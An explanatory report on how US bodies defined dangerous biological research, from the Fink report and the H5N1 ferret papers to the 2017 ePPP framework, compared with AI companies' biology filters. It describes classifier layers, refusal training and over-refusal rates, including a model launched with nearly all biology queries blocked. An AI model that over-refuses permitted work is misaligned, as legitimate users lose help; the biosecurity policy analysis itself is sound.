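# Defining dangerous biological research: why experts disagreed, and what that means for AI filters

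## What committees and AI filters are each asked to decide

Some biological research could do serious harm if its products escaped from a laboratory, or if its results reached someone who wanted to hurt people. Since 2004, committees and agencies in the United States have tried to define which research is dangerous enough to need special review before anyone performs, funds or publishes it. Companies that build AI models now have a related problem. The public asks their models biology questions, and the companies use automatic filters to decide which ones get a full answer.

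### Why the same work can help and harm

Dangerous biology and useful biology often look alike in the laboratory. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a notice from the AI company about one of its models, gives live vaccines as the plainest case, because scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent in order to make one. Vaccine design raises a harder version of the problem. A designer wants to know how a virus might change to escape the vaccine, because a vaccine that fails against next year's strain is of little use. A hostile reader can learn from the same experiment what sort of change would defeat the vaccine.

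Experts disagree about how much good such experiments have done. For *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the literature and interviewed eight experts. Four said that research which makes pathogens more dangerous had helped lead to vaccines and treatments, and four disagreed. Seven of the eight agreed that it carries risks. None of the literature identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely come from this research, although one expert held that COVID-19 had, "beyond a reasonable doubt". Eight hand-picked experts can't stand in for the whole field, but their answers suggest that a reviewer has to weigh a harm that may never happen against a benefit that half the field may not believe in.

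Specialists distinguish accidental harm from deliberate harm. Biosafety covers the practices, equipment and containment that keep people from unintentionally exposing themselves or others to a pathogen. Biosecurity means protecting dangerous organisms, materials and information from theft, misuse and intentional release. Both definitions follow the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the federal policy now in force. It is a biosafety failure when a technician catches an infection at work, and a biosecurity failure when someone steals a sample or uses a published result to make a weapon.

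Committees have to consider both biosafety and biosecurity, and may turn down an honest team because its containment is not good enough. An AI filter deals almost entirely with biosecurity, because it controls information and cannot inspect an airlock or a training record. So a category written for committees may not fully suit a filter. Some research belongs in the category because of the harm a leak of the organism could cause, which doesn't determine whether answering a question about the research would help an attacker.

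### Gain-of-function research

Much of the public argument has been about the phrase "gain-of-function research", which is a poor guide to danger. Broadly, it means any research in which scientists alter an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger trait, and most such work does not involve pathogens.

For *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (2026), Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues searched PubMed, the standard index of biomedical papers, and found 20,099 papers that used the term "gain of function" in the title or abstract. About 73% of these dealt with mutations in genes, mostly human, in fields such as cancer and neurobiology, and mentioned no microbe. Only 145 papers, fewer than 1%, looked dangerous under US policy's seven criteria. Of those, 59 were reviews, commentaries or policy papers, and 47 were experiments on resistance to antimicrobial drugs. The team judged 15 of the remaining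 39 experiments to be the dangerous kind. Other reviewers might well draw the line elsewhere, and a title and abstract are weak evidence about an experiment, but no plausible change to the classification would make the dangerous papers a large share of the 20,099.

The phrase "gain of function" also misses relevant papers. Godbold and colleagues also collected 62 papers in which researchers had given a microbe a harmful function from a different species, and only a dozen used the phrase in the title or abstract. Anyone who screened for it would stop many cancer papers and miss most of the work that oversight is meant to catch.

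### The Select Agent list

A list of organisms is much easier to apply than a phrase. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins*, two US laws passed in 2002 require the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture to keep lists of organisms and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants, and to review them at least every two years. The January 14, 2025 edition, *HHS and USDA Select Agents and Toxins*, has 63 numbered entries, including the smallpox virus, the anthrax bacterium, ricin, foot-and-mouth disease virus and several crop diseases. Fifteen entries are labeled "Tier 1", which marks the agents that pose the greatest risk through misuse.

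By law, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates who may possess, use or transfer anything on the list. In 2024 the program had 230 registered organizations and 8,902 active security assessments of people, and it denied access to 18.

Two people who read a list-based rule will nearly always agree on whether an organism is on the list, but the rule names organisms, while much of the danger lies in what someone does with them. Of the 15 dangerous experiments that Godbold and colleagues counted, 12 involved bacteria or viruses, and none of these was a select agent. The list also changes, and five agents came off it in January 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. They included three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and can pass to people, and that were presumably as dangerous after the change as before it.

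### Who judges a project

Judging the experiment as well as the organism requires people, and the federal policy of July 2026 gives the task to several in turn. The first is the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project. Before applying for federal money, the investigator must decide whether the work falls, or might fall, into the prohibited category and attest to the answer in writing.

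If the answer is "it might", the institutional review entity at the investigator's university or company works with the investigator on a first analysis of risks and benefits. This entity is a committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences and no stake in the project. If a funding agency is interested in the project, the committee and the investigator prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan covers changes to the experiment, as well as safeguards such as cybersecurity and limits on who may enter the laboratory. The application also names the key personnel and their institutions, including any collaborators abroad.

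The funding agency then checks the investigator's statement and looks for dangerous projects that investigators and institutions have missed. It sends doubtful cases to a single federal panel, the independent third-party review body, whose members are to come from fields including microbiology, ethics and law enforcement. The panel should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 for urgent cases. The policy gave agencies until October 18, 2026 to set up the panel, and gives institutions until January 16, 2027 to form their own committees.

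The journal is the last stage, and the policy only suggests that its editors consider a stricter review than usual. The experiment is over by then, so the editors can decide only what to publish.

Reviewers in this chain can do more than approve or reject a project. GAO describes committees at federal health agencies that ask a researcher to modify a project or add safeguards, and that withhold approval until the researcher has dealt with every concern. The process is weakest at the start, because everything after the investigator's statement depends on the investigator recognizing the problem, or on someone further along noticing that the investigator did not. As a partial check, the federal panel may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which investigators declared their work harmless.

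### What an AI filter is

In this report, an AI filter is any automatic system that decides whether an AI model may answer a biological request. Developers run these filters mainly because a biological attack could spread far beyond its first target, and because a language model, unlike a web page, can help a person through an unfamiliar process in real time. Both reasons appear in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The company's early evidence was mixed. In trials on paper, people with access to its models wrote much better plans for acquiring a weapon than people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial of basic procedures with eight participants found no advantage. Models have improved a good deal since, and by August 2026 Anthropic judged that its Fable 5 model could give a malicious user significant help.

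The filter usually has two layers, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes both. In one, the company trains the model itself to refuse explicitly harmful requests. For requests that could serve either harmful or legitimate purposes, such as questions about virology experiments, the training steers the model towards general explanation and away from step-by-step instructions.

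The other layer is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that sorts text into categories. It screens the user's request and the model's answer before the answer is sent, and the system blocks the reply if either falls into a forbidden category. Anthropic's version sends the request to a less capable model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains the classifiers separately from the model that refuses requests, so that a request that gets past one is less likely to get past the other.

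Filters make two kinds of error. An over-refusal, or false positive, blocks a legitimate request, such as a nurse's question about a patient's infection. A missed hazard, or false negative, lets through a request that the filter should have blocked. Tightening a filter to reduce missed hazards normally causes more over-refusals, unless the filter also gets better at distinguishing legitimate requests from dangerous ones. OpenAI's figures for its own refusal training show this pattern on a small scale. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the safety score on the most severe biology prompts rose from 0.943 to 0.998, while the score for answering harmless prompts fell from 0.989 to 0.978.

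Because real attackers must be rare, a model that scores 0.978 could still refuse many harmless requests for each hazardous one it receives. Suppose that one biology request in 100,000 is hazardous (the figure is invented, since nobody has published a real one). A model that wrongly refuses 2.2% of harmless requests would then refuse about 2,200 of them for each hazardous request it received. Everyday questions are probably easier than OpenAI's test prompts, so the true ratio may be lower. Developers sometimes deliberately accept a much higher ratio. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, reasoning that misuse could be catastrophic and that biologists could wait.

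### What each has to go on

| | Review committee | AI filter |
|---|---|---|
| Material | A full proposal, with an assessment of risks and benefits and a plan to reduce the risk | Often a few lines of text |
| People | A named team with known employers | Usually a stranger |
| Laboratory | A known institution, open to questions about its containment | Unknown |
| Time | Weeks, and up to about 90 days at the federal panel | Seconds |
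| Follow-up | Questions to the team, changes to the experiment | Little or none before the answer goes out |
| Possible outcomes | Approve, modify, reject | Answer, answer in general terms, block, pass to a weaker model |

The most serious gap is probably that a filter doesn't know who is asking. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, points out that the same query can be harmless or harmful depending on who made it and why. Without that information, a safety system sometimes chooses arbitrarily, refusing legitimate users and helping harmful ones. A committee can call an applicant's department to check a claim like "I work on vaccines", while a filter has only the statement, which anyone could have typed.

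Some current systems use more than "a few lines from a stranger". Anthropic's checks on Fable also cover files, web search results and anything else the model reads, and OpenAI may have a human review an account that repeatedly triggers alarms. More text gives a filter more information, but it doesn't show that any of it is true.

A single mistake may matter less for a filter than for a committee. A committee that wrongly approves a project has approved the whole project. OpenAI's working hypothesis is that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so one bad answer that gets past the filter should rarely be enough. This hypothesis gets weaker as models become able to do more in a single answer.

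Committees have advantages over AI filters, including access to the full proposal, but experts still disagree about what is dangerous. *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), a summary of the work by Godbold and colleagues from a longtime collaborator of several of them, reports how three biodefense professionals, each with more than 15 years of experience, judged 22 published papers on viruses. They agreed on 15 and split on 7, even though the research was finished and they could see the results.

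More information may not resolve the disagreement among experts. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, an essay by founding members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on dual-use research, describes years of debate in which well-meaning, informed people often could not agree. It attributes the deadlock to questions of risk and benefit, which are ultimately questions of value. A classifier learns from examples that people have labeled, so when they disagree, somebody has to choose whose label it learns. It is unclear whether a classifier can apply a category that experts apply inconsistently.

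## Dual-use research of concern and the bird flu papers

Most American definitions of dangerous research derive from *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 book by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. People usually call it the Fink report, after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee that wrote it.

The committee was responding to the anthrax letters of 2001 and to a few published experiments that had frightened people. In the most famous one, scientists in Australia were trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents and instead made a mousepox virus that killed even immunized mice. Critics worried that the paper might help someone make smallpox deadlier, as Rappert explains in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014). At the time, no national or international body was responsible for assessing an experiment's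 potential for misuse before scientists carried it out.

### Seven kinds of experiment

The Fink committee proposed that informed scientists should discuss seven kinds of experiment in advance, or at least before anyone published them in full. These "experiments of concern" would:

1. make a vaccine ineffective
2. make a disease agent resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
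4. make a pathogen spread more easily
5. change which species a pathogen can infect
6. help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
7. make an agent or toxin easier to use as a weapon

The seven kinds describe effects and apply to any microbe. The committee meant them as illustrations and expected later reviewers to add threats from other parts of biology.

The Fink committee meant the seven categories to trigger review, not to prohibit research. A scientist would state on a form whether a project fell into one of them, the university's biosafety committee would weigh the benefits against the dangers, and hard cases would go to a national committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The Fink committee wanted scientists to govern themselves because it thought the judgments were qualitative and differed from case to case. It admitted that a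 specialist in one field may not see what a result means in another. It left decisions about publication to journals. It feared that "inevitably general and vague categories" would scare researchers away from biodefense, and thought this a bigger risk than the occasional dangerous paper.

The committee also asked for a standing board of scientists and security experts. The government agreed and created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

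### The definition, phrase by phrase

The NSABB's first problem was that nearly all biology could help somebody do harm. Patterson (2012), an NIH official, made the same point in a talk to research universities and said the goal was to find the subset of research whose results someone could most readily misuse. In 2007 the board named that subset "dual-use research of concern", or DURC. Research qualifies if, "based on current understanding", it can be "reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could "directly misapply" to threaten public health, crops, animals, the environment or supplies. In 2012 the government narrowed the definition by changing "a threat" to "a significant threat with broad potential consequences".

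"Reasonably anticipated" requires a reviewer to predict an experiment's results from what biologists know on the day of the review. The scientist's intentions don't matter, which is sensible, since the Australians intended only to control mice. It is harder to say whether a competent reviewer should have foreseen their result. According to Rappert, the Australians have argued that other people's earlier work had already indicated how to make viruses more lethal. The reviewer also has to make a value judgment, because the definition gives no probability. A reviewer who puts the chance of a dangerous result at 5% still has to decide whether that counts as "anticipated".

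To decide whether research could be "directly misapplied", a reviewer has to estimate how much work lies between the result and a usable weapon, and who could do that work. The word "directly" presumably excludes basic discoveries that would take years of further development, but nobody has fixed how many steps are too many. Rappert points out that the reviewer must also consider unknown users and an open-ended range of weapons, with no time limit. Virologists can estimate the laboratory work but usually know little about terrorists. Intelligence analysts know more about terrorists but have trouble judging the laboratory work. Rappert cites a study of how US analysts assessed the bird flu experiments, which concluded that the analysts lacked the means to evaluate the hands-on know-how involved.

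Deciding whether research poses a "significant threat" is partly a matter of estimating how much damage misuse would do. But two reviewers who agree on the estimate can still disagree about whether the damage is "significant", and more data won't settle that. The definition also covers very different kinds of harm, so a reviewer may have to decide whether a disease that ruins wheat harvests is worse than one that kills a few dozen people.

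The definition of DURC does not mention benefits. The label means only that a project needs closer review, and the project can still go ahead. Reviewers weigh the benefits at the next stage. The NSABB's 2007 framework set out who should do this and when, but not how.

### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The government took more than four years to respond officially to the framework. In March 2012, it told federal agencies to check the research they funded against a list of 15 agents and toxins, including the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and highly pathogenic bird flu, and against seven effects that overlap heavily with the Fink committee's seven kinds of experiment. The agencies had to apply the definition only to projects that involved a listed agent and were likely to produce a listed effect.

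A second policy gave the same task to universities and other institutions that received federal money for life-science research. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) announced it that September, and institutions had a year to prepare. The policy did not cover officially recognized weakened strains of the 15 agents, computer modeling, or work that used only genes from a listed agent. Institutions with no federal money for life sciences did not have to follow the policy, but the government strongly encouraged them to set up a similar review.

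### Lists against criteria

A list is easy to agree on and quick to use. A scientist without security training can check it in a minute, and a laboratory can tell before applying for funding whether it faces extra review.

The government said it kept the 15 agents because many institutions had never reviewed research for misuse, and it wanted them to start with a well-defined set. Of the 18 public comments on whether to widen the scope, 11 favored the proposed scope or something narrower and seven favored something wider. But over half of all the responses to the draft came from universities, hospitals and other research institutions, many of which would have to do the extra work, so the count is better evidence of concern about the workload than of how dangerous the research was.

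The best-known criticism of lists had appeared eight years earlier in the National Academies' *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006), usually called the Lemon-Relman report after its two chairs. The report dealt with the Select Agent list, from which the government later drew its 15 agents. The committee wrote, "Lists are inherently problematic." It expected any list of future threats to go out of date within months, because new techniques kept appearing, some of them while the committee was still working. It also thought a list could make people feel safe about whatever was not on it.

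The policy's list of 15 agents included no coronavirus, although SARS had killed nearly 800 people about a decade earlier. A project to make a coronavirus more transmissible could therefore have had one of the seven effects and still fallen outside the policy.

Lists also flag harmless work. The Fink report had already warned that fragments of DNA from a select agent may pose no risk. According to figures that NIH compiled in early 2012, which Rappert reports, NIH had 785 projects that used high-consequence pathogens or toxins and designated ten of them as DURC. If those designations were right, a rule that looked only at the organism would have flagged 775 projects unnecessarily. This is a good argument for adding the seven effects, which a reviewer can use to clear most such projects quickly.

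The Lemon-Relman committee wanted reviewers to look at the properties that make an agent dangerous, and at how new technology could change them. Criteria like these can cover organisms that nobody has thought to list. The committee also accepted that the government might occasionally need to restrict research or publication, but it "labored without much success" to define criteria for doing so. Everyone could agree on suppressing a detailed recipe for a weapon, but the members found it hard to say what counts as a recipe. They also conceded that a government with limited money has to set priorities, which requires some kind of list, and suggested separate lists for separate purposes.

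*Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) describes a later Dutch tool that shows how criteria work in daily use. It is a web questionnaire from the Netherlands Biosecurity Office, with 15 yes-or-no questions about an agent, the knowledge a project will produce and the consequences of misuse. It covers much more than a list of pathogens, including low-risk microbes and economic and social harm. One of its examples is yeast that turns sugar into opiates, which no such list would contain. However, the questionnaire leaves the decision to a biosafety adviser, whom the researcher should consult after any "yes" or "unknown". Even 15 answers of "no" do not rule out a problem.

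One commenter on the 2014 policy suggested dropping the list and keeping the seven effects, which would have brought US policy back close to the Fink report. The government promised to consider a wider scope once institutions had some experience.

### Why early reviews found so little

Ten projects out of 785 was a high rate for the period. Rappert collected the figures he could find from journals and funders. The American Society for Microbiology sent three out of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts for extra security review. Between 2005 and 2008, Nature's publisher identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions, about one in 2,600, and rejected none of them for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a large British funder, flagged three proposals up to the end of 2006 and two more between 2009 and early 2014. It turned down the last two because the science was not good enough.

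Perhaps there was very little dangerous research to find. The NSABB expected this in 2007, and Godbold and colleagues' low count of dangerous papers supports it. Many scientists also doubt that terrorists would bother with advanced research. In *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, Oeschger and Jenal (2018) report discussions with 46 people in Switzerland, nearly all academic scientists. Most thought misuse very unlikely, partly because an attacker could find dangerous pathogens in nature.

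The same discussions support another explanation, that researchers don't recognize the problem. Participants who worked on dangerous pathogens or in synthetic biology knew about dual use, but they said awareness was low in other fields among colleagues, students and even biosafety officers. Only one of more than 30 institutes had specific guidelines. The participants had agreed to spend time discussing misuse, so researchers in the average laboratory were probably less aware than they were. Low awareness matters because reviews start with the investigator, who also has an interest in clearing the project.

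Rappert puts more weight on how reviewers frame the question. They look at one experiment or manuscript at a time, and since science builds on earlier work, someone can nearly always argue that the new paper adds little to what an attacker could already read. Reviewers also tend to assume that research will bring benefits, but expect anyone who raises a concern to prove harm. Under those rules, almost nothing will fail review. He suggests looking at whole lines of research instead, and asking which to fund in the first place.

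Some screening may also happen before any formal review. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six respondents said they had changed something about their research because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and people who worry about bioterrorism were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be much lower.

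To separate these explanations, independent experts would need to do a second review of a sample of projects that passed. Rappert found few published figures even on the first round of reviews. In one clear case, however, the early stages failed.

### The two H5N1 papers

In 2011 two laboratories finished studies of H5N1, a bird flu virus that can kill people but spreads poorly among them. Both reported altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*.

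NIH had funded both studies, and both clearly fell within the Fink report's seven kinds of experiment. Yet *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014) recounts that the alarm came only when the manuscripts reached White House security staff, who alerted the Department of Health and Human Services, which asked the NSABB for advice. Ehrlich, a retired judge who sat on the board, thought someone should have raised the issue while the scientists were still designing the research. By the time the board saw the papers, the viruses existed and it could discuss only what to publish.

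On December 20, 2011, the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let others repeat the work. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a 2024 review. The members thought the likely benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of wild birds did not justify the risk of misuse. In the dispute that followed, about 40 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments, and the pause lasted about a year.

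The World Health Organization held a meeting on the papers in Geneva in February 2012, where the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their results. Unlike the board, the participants wanted both papers published in full, once there was a plan for explaining them to the public. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, a news feature on the controversy, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed the resulting letter. A few days later, the US government asked the NSABB to look at revised versions of the papers.

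The board met again on March 29 and 30. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further clarifications.

### What changed between the votes

The official explanation, in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), cites the revised manuscripts, new data on how the virus was evolving in the wild, and a classified security briefing. The majority now thought that neither paper described a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that Fouchier had said much the same at an open meeting in February, where he described his virus as less transmissible and less harmful than the first press reports had suggested. He was partly to blame for those reports because he had earlier called it "probably one of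 the most dangerous viruses you can make" (quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*).

The benefits also looked larger to the majority, because the field data suggested that knowing which mutations mattered could help health officials judge circulating strains and choose vaccines. The majority also worried that other countries would stop sharing information if the United States appeared to be holding back something useful.

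But the board had another reason to support publication, unrelated to how dangerous the papers were. It had recommended redaction on the assumption that somebody could send the missing details to scientists who needed them. "They found out they couldn't make redaction work," the board member Ken Berns says in *One Study, Two Paths*, because no good international mechanism existed and no agency would take on the job. CTV News reported that export-control laws would have blocked the sharing of redacted data, and that one member said the board would have preferred to stay with redaction. If so, some members voted for publication to avoid total secrecy, and more of them were still uneasy than the 12 to 6 vote suggests.

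One member made a harsher accusation in a letter to NIH that leaked to the press, writing that the board had cared less about a robust analysis than about "how to get us out of this difficult situation". The accusation is difficult to assess from outside because the meetings were closed, but NIH was an interested party. The director of the NIH institute that had funded both studies sat on the board as an ex officio member. Ehrlich later argued for an independent commission in which a project's funder would have only a limited part in discussing it.

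### What the six dissenters argued

The minority disagreed with the majority about what Fouchier's manuscript contained. The majority wrote that the data were "not immediately enabling". The minority called the same data "immediately and directly enabling", because they believed the altered viruses spread through the air and still appeared to be as harmful as the original strain. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper, which is why the vote on it was unanimous. All 18 people had the same manuscript, the same briefings and a chance to question the authors, but they could not agree on a point that sounds purely scientific.

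The minority also doubted the benefits. It argued that viruses in nature might evolve along different paths from those in a laboratory, so focusing on these mutations could distract health officials from more important ones. It added that existing surveillance was too slow to spot a dangerous new strain before it spread. The majority didn't really answer the second objection. It said the information could improve surveillance, but conceded that the idea needed more research.

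Michael Osterholm and David Relman, two prominent critics who served on the board, went beyond the evidence about this virus and invoked the precautionary principle. Relman had also co-chaired the Lemon-Relman committee. Rappert summarizes their view as being that a possible pandemic was so grave, and the benefits so unclear, that the board should err on the side of avoiding harm. Osterholm also feared accidents. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes him as convinced that the H1N1 flu of 1977 had leaked from a Russian laboratory, which implies that laboratories repeating Fouchier's work could also have a leak. Someone who accepts every factual claim the majority made could still side with Osterholm and Relman by giving more weight to a small chance of catastrophe.

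The case also shows that labeling research as DURC does not settle whether to publish it. The whole board agreed that both papers still raised dual-use concerns, and it recommended publication anyway. Its general rule was to support open publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a "significant and near-term risk", or unless the danger was too great for any benefit to justify. The 2007 definition of DURC has no time limit, but the majority asked whether the papers were "immediately" enabling. That test was narrower than the one that had brought the papers to the board, and a paper that would help an attacker in ten years could pass it.

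Both sides wanted a secure way to share sensitive results with people who needed them. Authors can sometimes withhold sensitive details voluntarily. In 2013, researchers who reported a new type of botulinum toxin consulted federal agencies and withheld its genetic sequence from publication until an antitoxin existed. The board also asked the government for guidance on experiments that change how an animal virus spreads or which species it infects. No specific guidelines covered such work on flu, and in 2014 the government paused funding for some of it.

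### The Dutch export license

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, 2012. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export. European Union law requires a license to send certain technology out of the Union, including technology related to listed pathogens. *Science* is an American journal, so in the government's view Fouchier needed permission to submit the revised paper. He applied under protest, the government granted the license in April, and *Science* published the paper in June.

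Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licensing requirement in court on principle. The law exempts "basic scientific research", meaning work that scientists do mainly to understand something and not for a specific practical purpose. Fouchier's side argued that a study of how flu viruses become transmissible qualified, and that licensing would let officials decide what virologists may publish. The government reasonably replied that most university research could be described as basic, so a generous reading of the exemption would leave little for the law to control.

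Fouchier's supporters had stressed the work's practical value for surveillance and vaccines to win over the NSABB, but the exemption covered only work whose main purpose was not practical. Both claims can be true, because research that seeks understanding often turns out to be useful, but arguing for one weakens the case for the other.

A court in Haarlem sided with the government in 2013. Two years later an appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the work was basic research.

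## Gain-of-function research of concern and enhanced pandemic pathogens

The argument over the bird flu papers was mainly about what journals should print. Within a few years, US officials were at least as worried about the viruses themselves, because a virus that infects a laboratory worker can start an outbreak even if nobody has published anything about it. The definition of DURC is poorly suited to that risk, because it covers results that someone could "directly misapply", and an accident can happen without bad intentions. Later definitions therefore dealt with the organism that an experiment would produce.

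### From papers to organisms

As a first step, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, began in February 2013 to review bird flu projects before funding them if the work might produce a virus that could spread through the air between mammals. That put the decision at the stage where Ehrlich thought it belonged, but the review covered very few viruses.

Laboratory accidents then widened the concern. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit of how HHS oversees this research, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory in June 2014, believing the bacteria were dead. A month later, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found viable smallpox virus in a cold room. Neither accident involved gain-of-function research, but federal laboratories that mishandled anthrax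 and smallpox could presumably mishandle an altered flu virus too.

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, worried more about human error than about equipment failure. A worker who is infected but feels well can carry a pathogen out of a lab even when its air filters work. "Accident after accident has been the result of human mistakes," he said in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

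### The 2014 funding pause

On October 17, 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new federal funding for research that could be "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. MERS, a coronavirus from the Middle East, had by then killed over a third of the people known to have caught it. The pause did not cover tests of natural viruses, unless the tests were likely to make them more harmful or transmissible. The head of a funding agency could make an exception for research urgently needed for public health or national security.

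The pause filled a gap in the DURC policies, whose 15 agents included no coronavirus. It did not bind privately funded researchers, although the government asked them to stop voluntarily. Officials planned to replace the pause within a year, but it lasted more than three.

NIH first counted about 18 affected projects, according to NPR. The later official figure was 21, and Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said in 2017 that 10 of those had eventually received funding through exemptions. So nearly half of the projects covered by the definition went ahead after case-by-case review.

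Much of the disagreement was over the words "in mammals." Ralph Baric, a leading coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, was altering the MERS virus to make mice ill. The natural virus does not harm mice, and scientists needed sick ones to test drugs and vaccines. When NPR asked whether this made the virus more dangerous, Baric replied, "If you're a mouse, the answer is probably yes." He argued that adapting a virus to mice makes it worse at infecting human cells, and that mice don't sneeze. NIH answered that a virus made more harmful to mammals might also be more harmful to people, and it asked him to stop until someone had assessed the risks.

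NIH had a fair reason to review the project, but the pause halted the work before that review took place. Kanta Subbarao, an NIH virologist who wanted to develop a similar mouse virus, had doubts about halting such work while MERS was still infecting people (KBIA, 2014).

Readers also disagreed about what would trigger the pause. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, a briefing for members of Congress, described it as covering projects whose "intent" was to enhance a virus. The government's wording depended on the expected result, whatever the scientist intended. Under the briefing's description, a team that expected to make a virus more dangerous as a side effect could have continued. Some scientists, however, were too cautious. At a public meeting in 2016, Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, said that many had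 stopped work because they feared the pause might apply to them and had no way to be sure.

### The NSABB's narrower category

The government asked the NSABB to recommend a permanent rule, and NIH hired Gryphon to assess the risks and benefits. The board settled on a category that it called "gain-of-function research of concern". Its working group explained the reasoning in a May 2016 draft of NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016). Research belongs in the category if reviewers can reasonably anticipate that it will generate a pathogen with both of these attributes:

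1. It is likely to be highly transmissible and to spread widely and uncontrollably among people.
2. It is likely to be highly virulent and to cause significant illness or death in people.

The working group defined a "highly transmissible" pathogen as one that people would keep passing to each other. It considered spread "uncontrollable" if health officials would have few options besides isolating patients and quarantining their contacts, perhaps because people lacked immunity or effective drugs were in short supply worldwide. A "highly virulent" pathogen causes severe disease, kills a large share of the people it infects, or both.

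This dealt with Baric's complaint, because a virus that threatened only mice would no longer count. The board also dropped the list of three viruses. It judged each line of research as a whole, so a team could not escape review by making a virus more transmissible in one project and deadlier in the next.

The word "highly" created a new difficulty because the working group set no threshold for it. The 2009 flu pandemic killed more than 12,000 people in the United States, but only a small fraction of those it infected. A reviewer who judged by the number of deaths would probably have called the virus highly virulent, while one who judged by the fatality rate might not have. The working group acknowledged that identifying gain-of-function research of concern would take expert judgment.

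The board expected this to produce inconsistent decisions. At its meeting that May, members discussed the risk that one institution's review committee would flag a study that another's would pass (NSABB, 2016). Patrick Fitch, of the Battelle National Biodefense Institute, proposed that the government collect the committees' decisions and share what they had learned.

The board also had trouble deciding how to treat immunity. A January draft, discussed at the board's previous meeting (NSABB 2016), listed resistance to disease control measures as a third attribute. By May the working group had included this in the meaning of "uncontrollable" instead. Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon told the board that its draft did not quite match his firm's findings on the relative risk of experiments in which a pathogen evades immunity. His objection became more important when new COVID-19 variants kept infecting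 people who had already been infected or vaccinated.

A flagged project could still be funded. The board proposed eight principles for making that decision and declined to list forbidden experiments. One principle was that the pathogen should be able to arise in nature, since studying a virus that would almost never evolve naturally does little to help prepare for the next pandemic.

### The 2017 framework

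HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) adopted the board's two attributes almost word for word, and the pause ended with its release that December. A pathogen with both attributes is a "potential pandemic pathogen". It is also "enhanced", making it an ePPP, if it results from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. The framework covers work reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an ePPP, so a laboratory that only receives one from a colleague may also need a review.

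HHS excluded natural pathogens from the definition of ePPPs, however dangerous they are. It also excluded pathogens that result from surveillance, such as collecting and sequencing samples, or from developing and making vaccines. Vaccine manufacturers often need a strain that grows quickly, and a long federal review could delay a vaccine during an outbreak.

The exclusion for natural pathogens follows from the word "enhanced". The other two exclusions depend on the purpose of the work, but a leaked virus is equally dangerous regardless of why it was made. Under the framework, a virus made more transmissible out of curiosity would be an ePPP, but not if the same work were done for vaccine development. HHS also left open what counts as vaccine development. Growing a production strain clearly counts, but a university team might argue that studying how a virus could escape future vaccines does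 too.

Under the framework, the agency that wants to fund a project first decides whether it might involve an ePPP. If so, a group at HHS reviews the project against eight criteria adapted from the board's principles and makes a recommendation, which the agency does not have to follow. One criterion is that the pathogen is a "credible source of a potential future human pandemic". Another is that no safer method could answer the same question equally well.

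Critics disliked the criteria more than the definition. Lipsitch called the framework "a small step forward", but he saw the criterion on safer methods as a loophole because some questions cannot be answered safely. For example, no harmless experiment can show whether a certain flu strain could become highly contagious, so research on that question would always meet the criterion. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that the framework did not explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks. Collins told reporters that the framework was not "a particularly significant change".

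### What "reasonably anticipated" means

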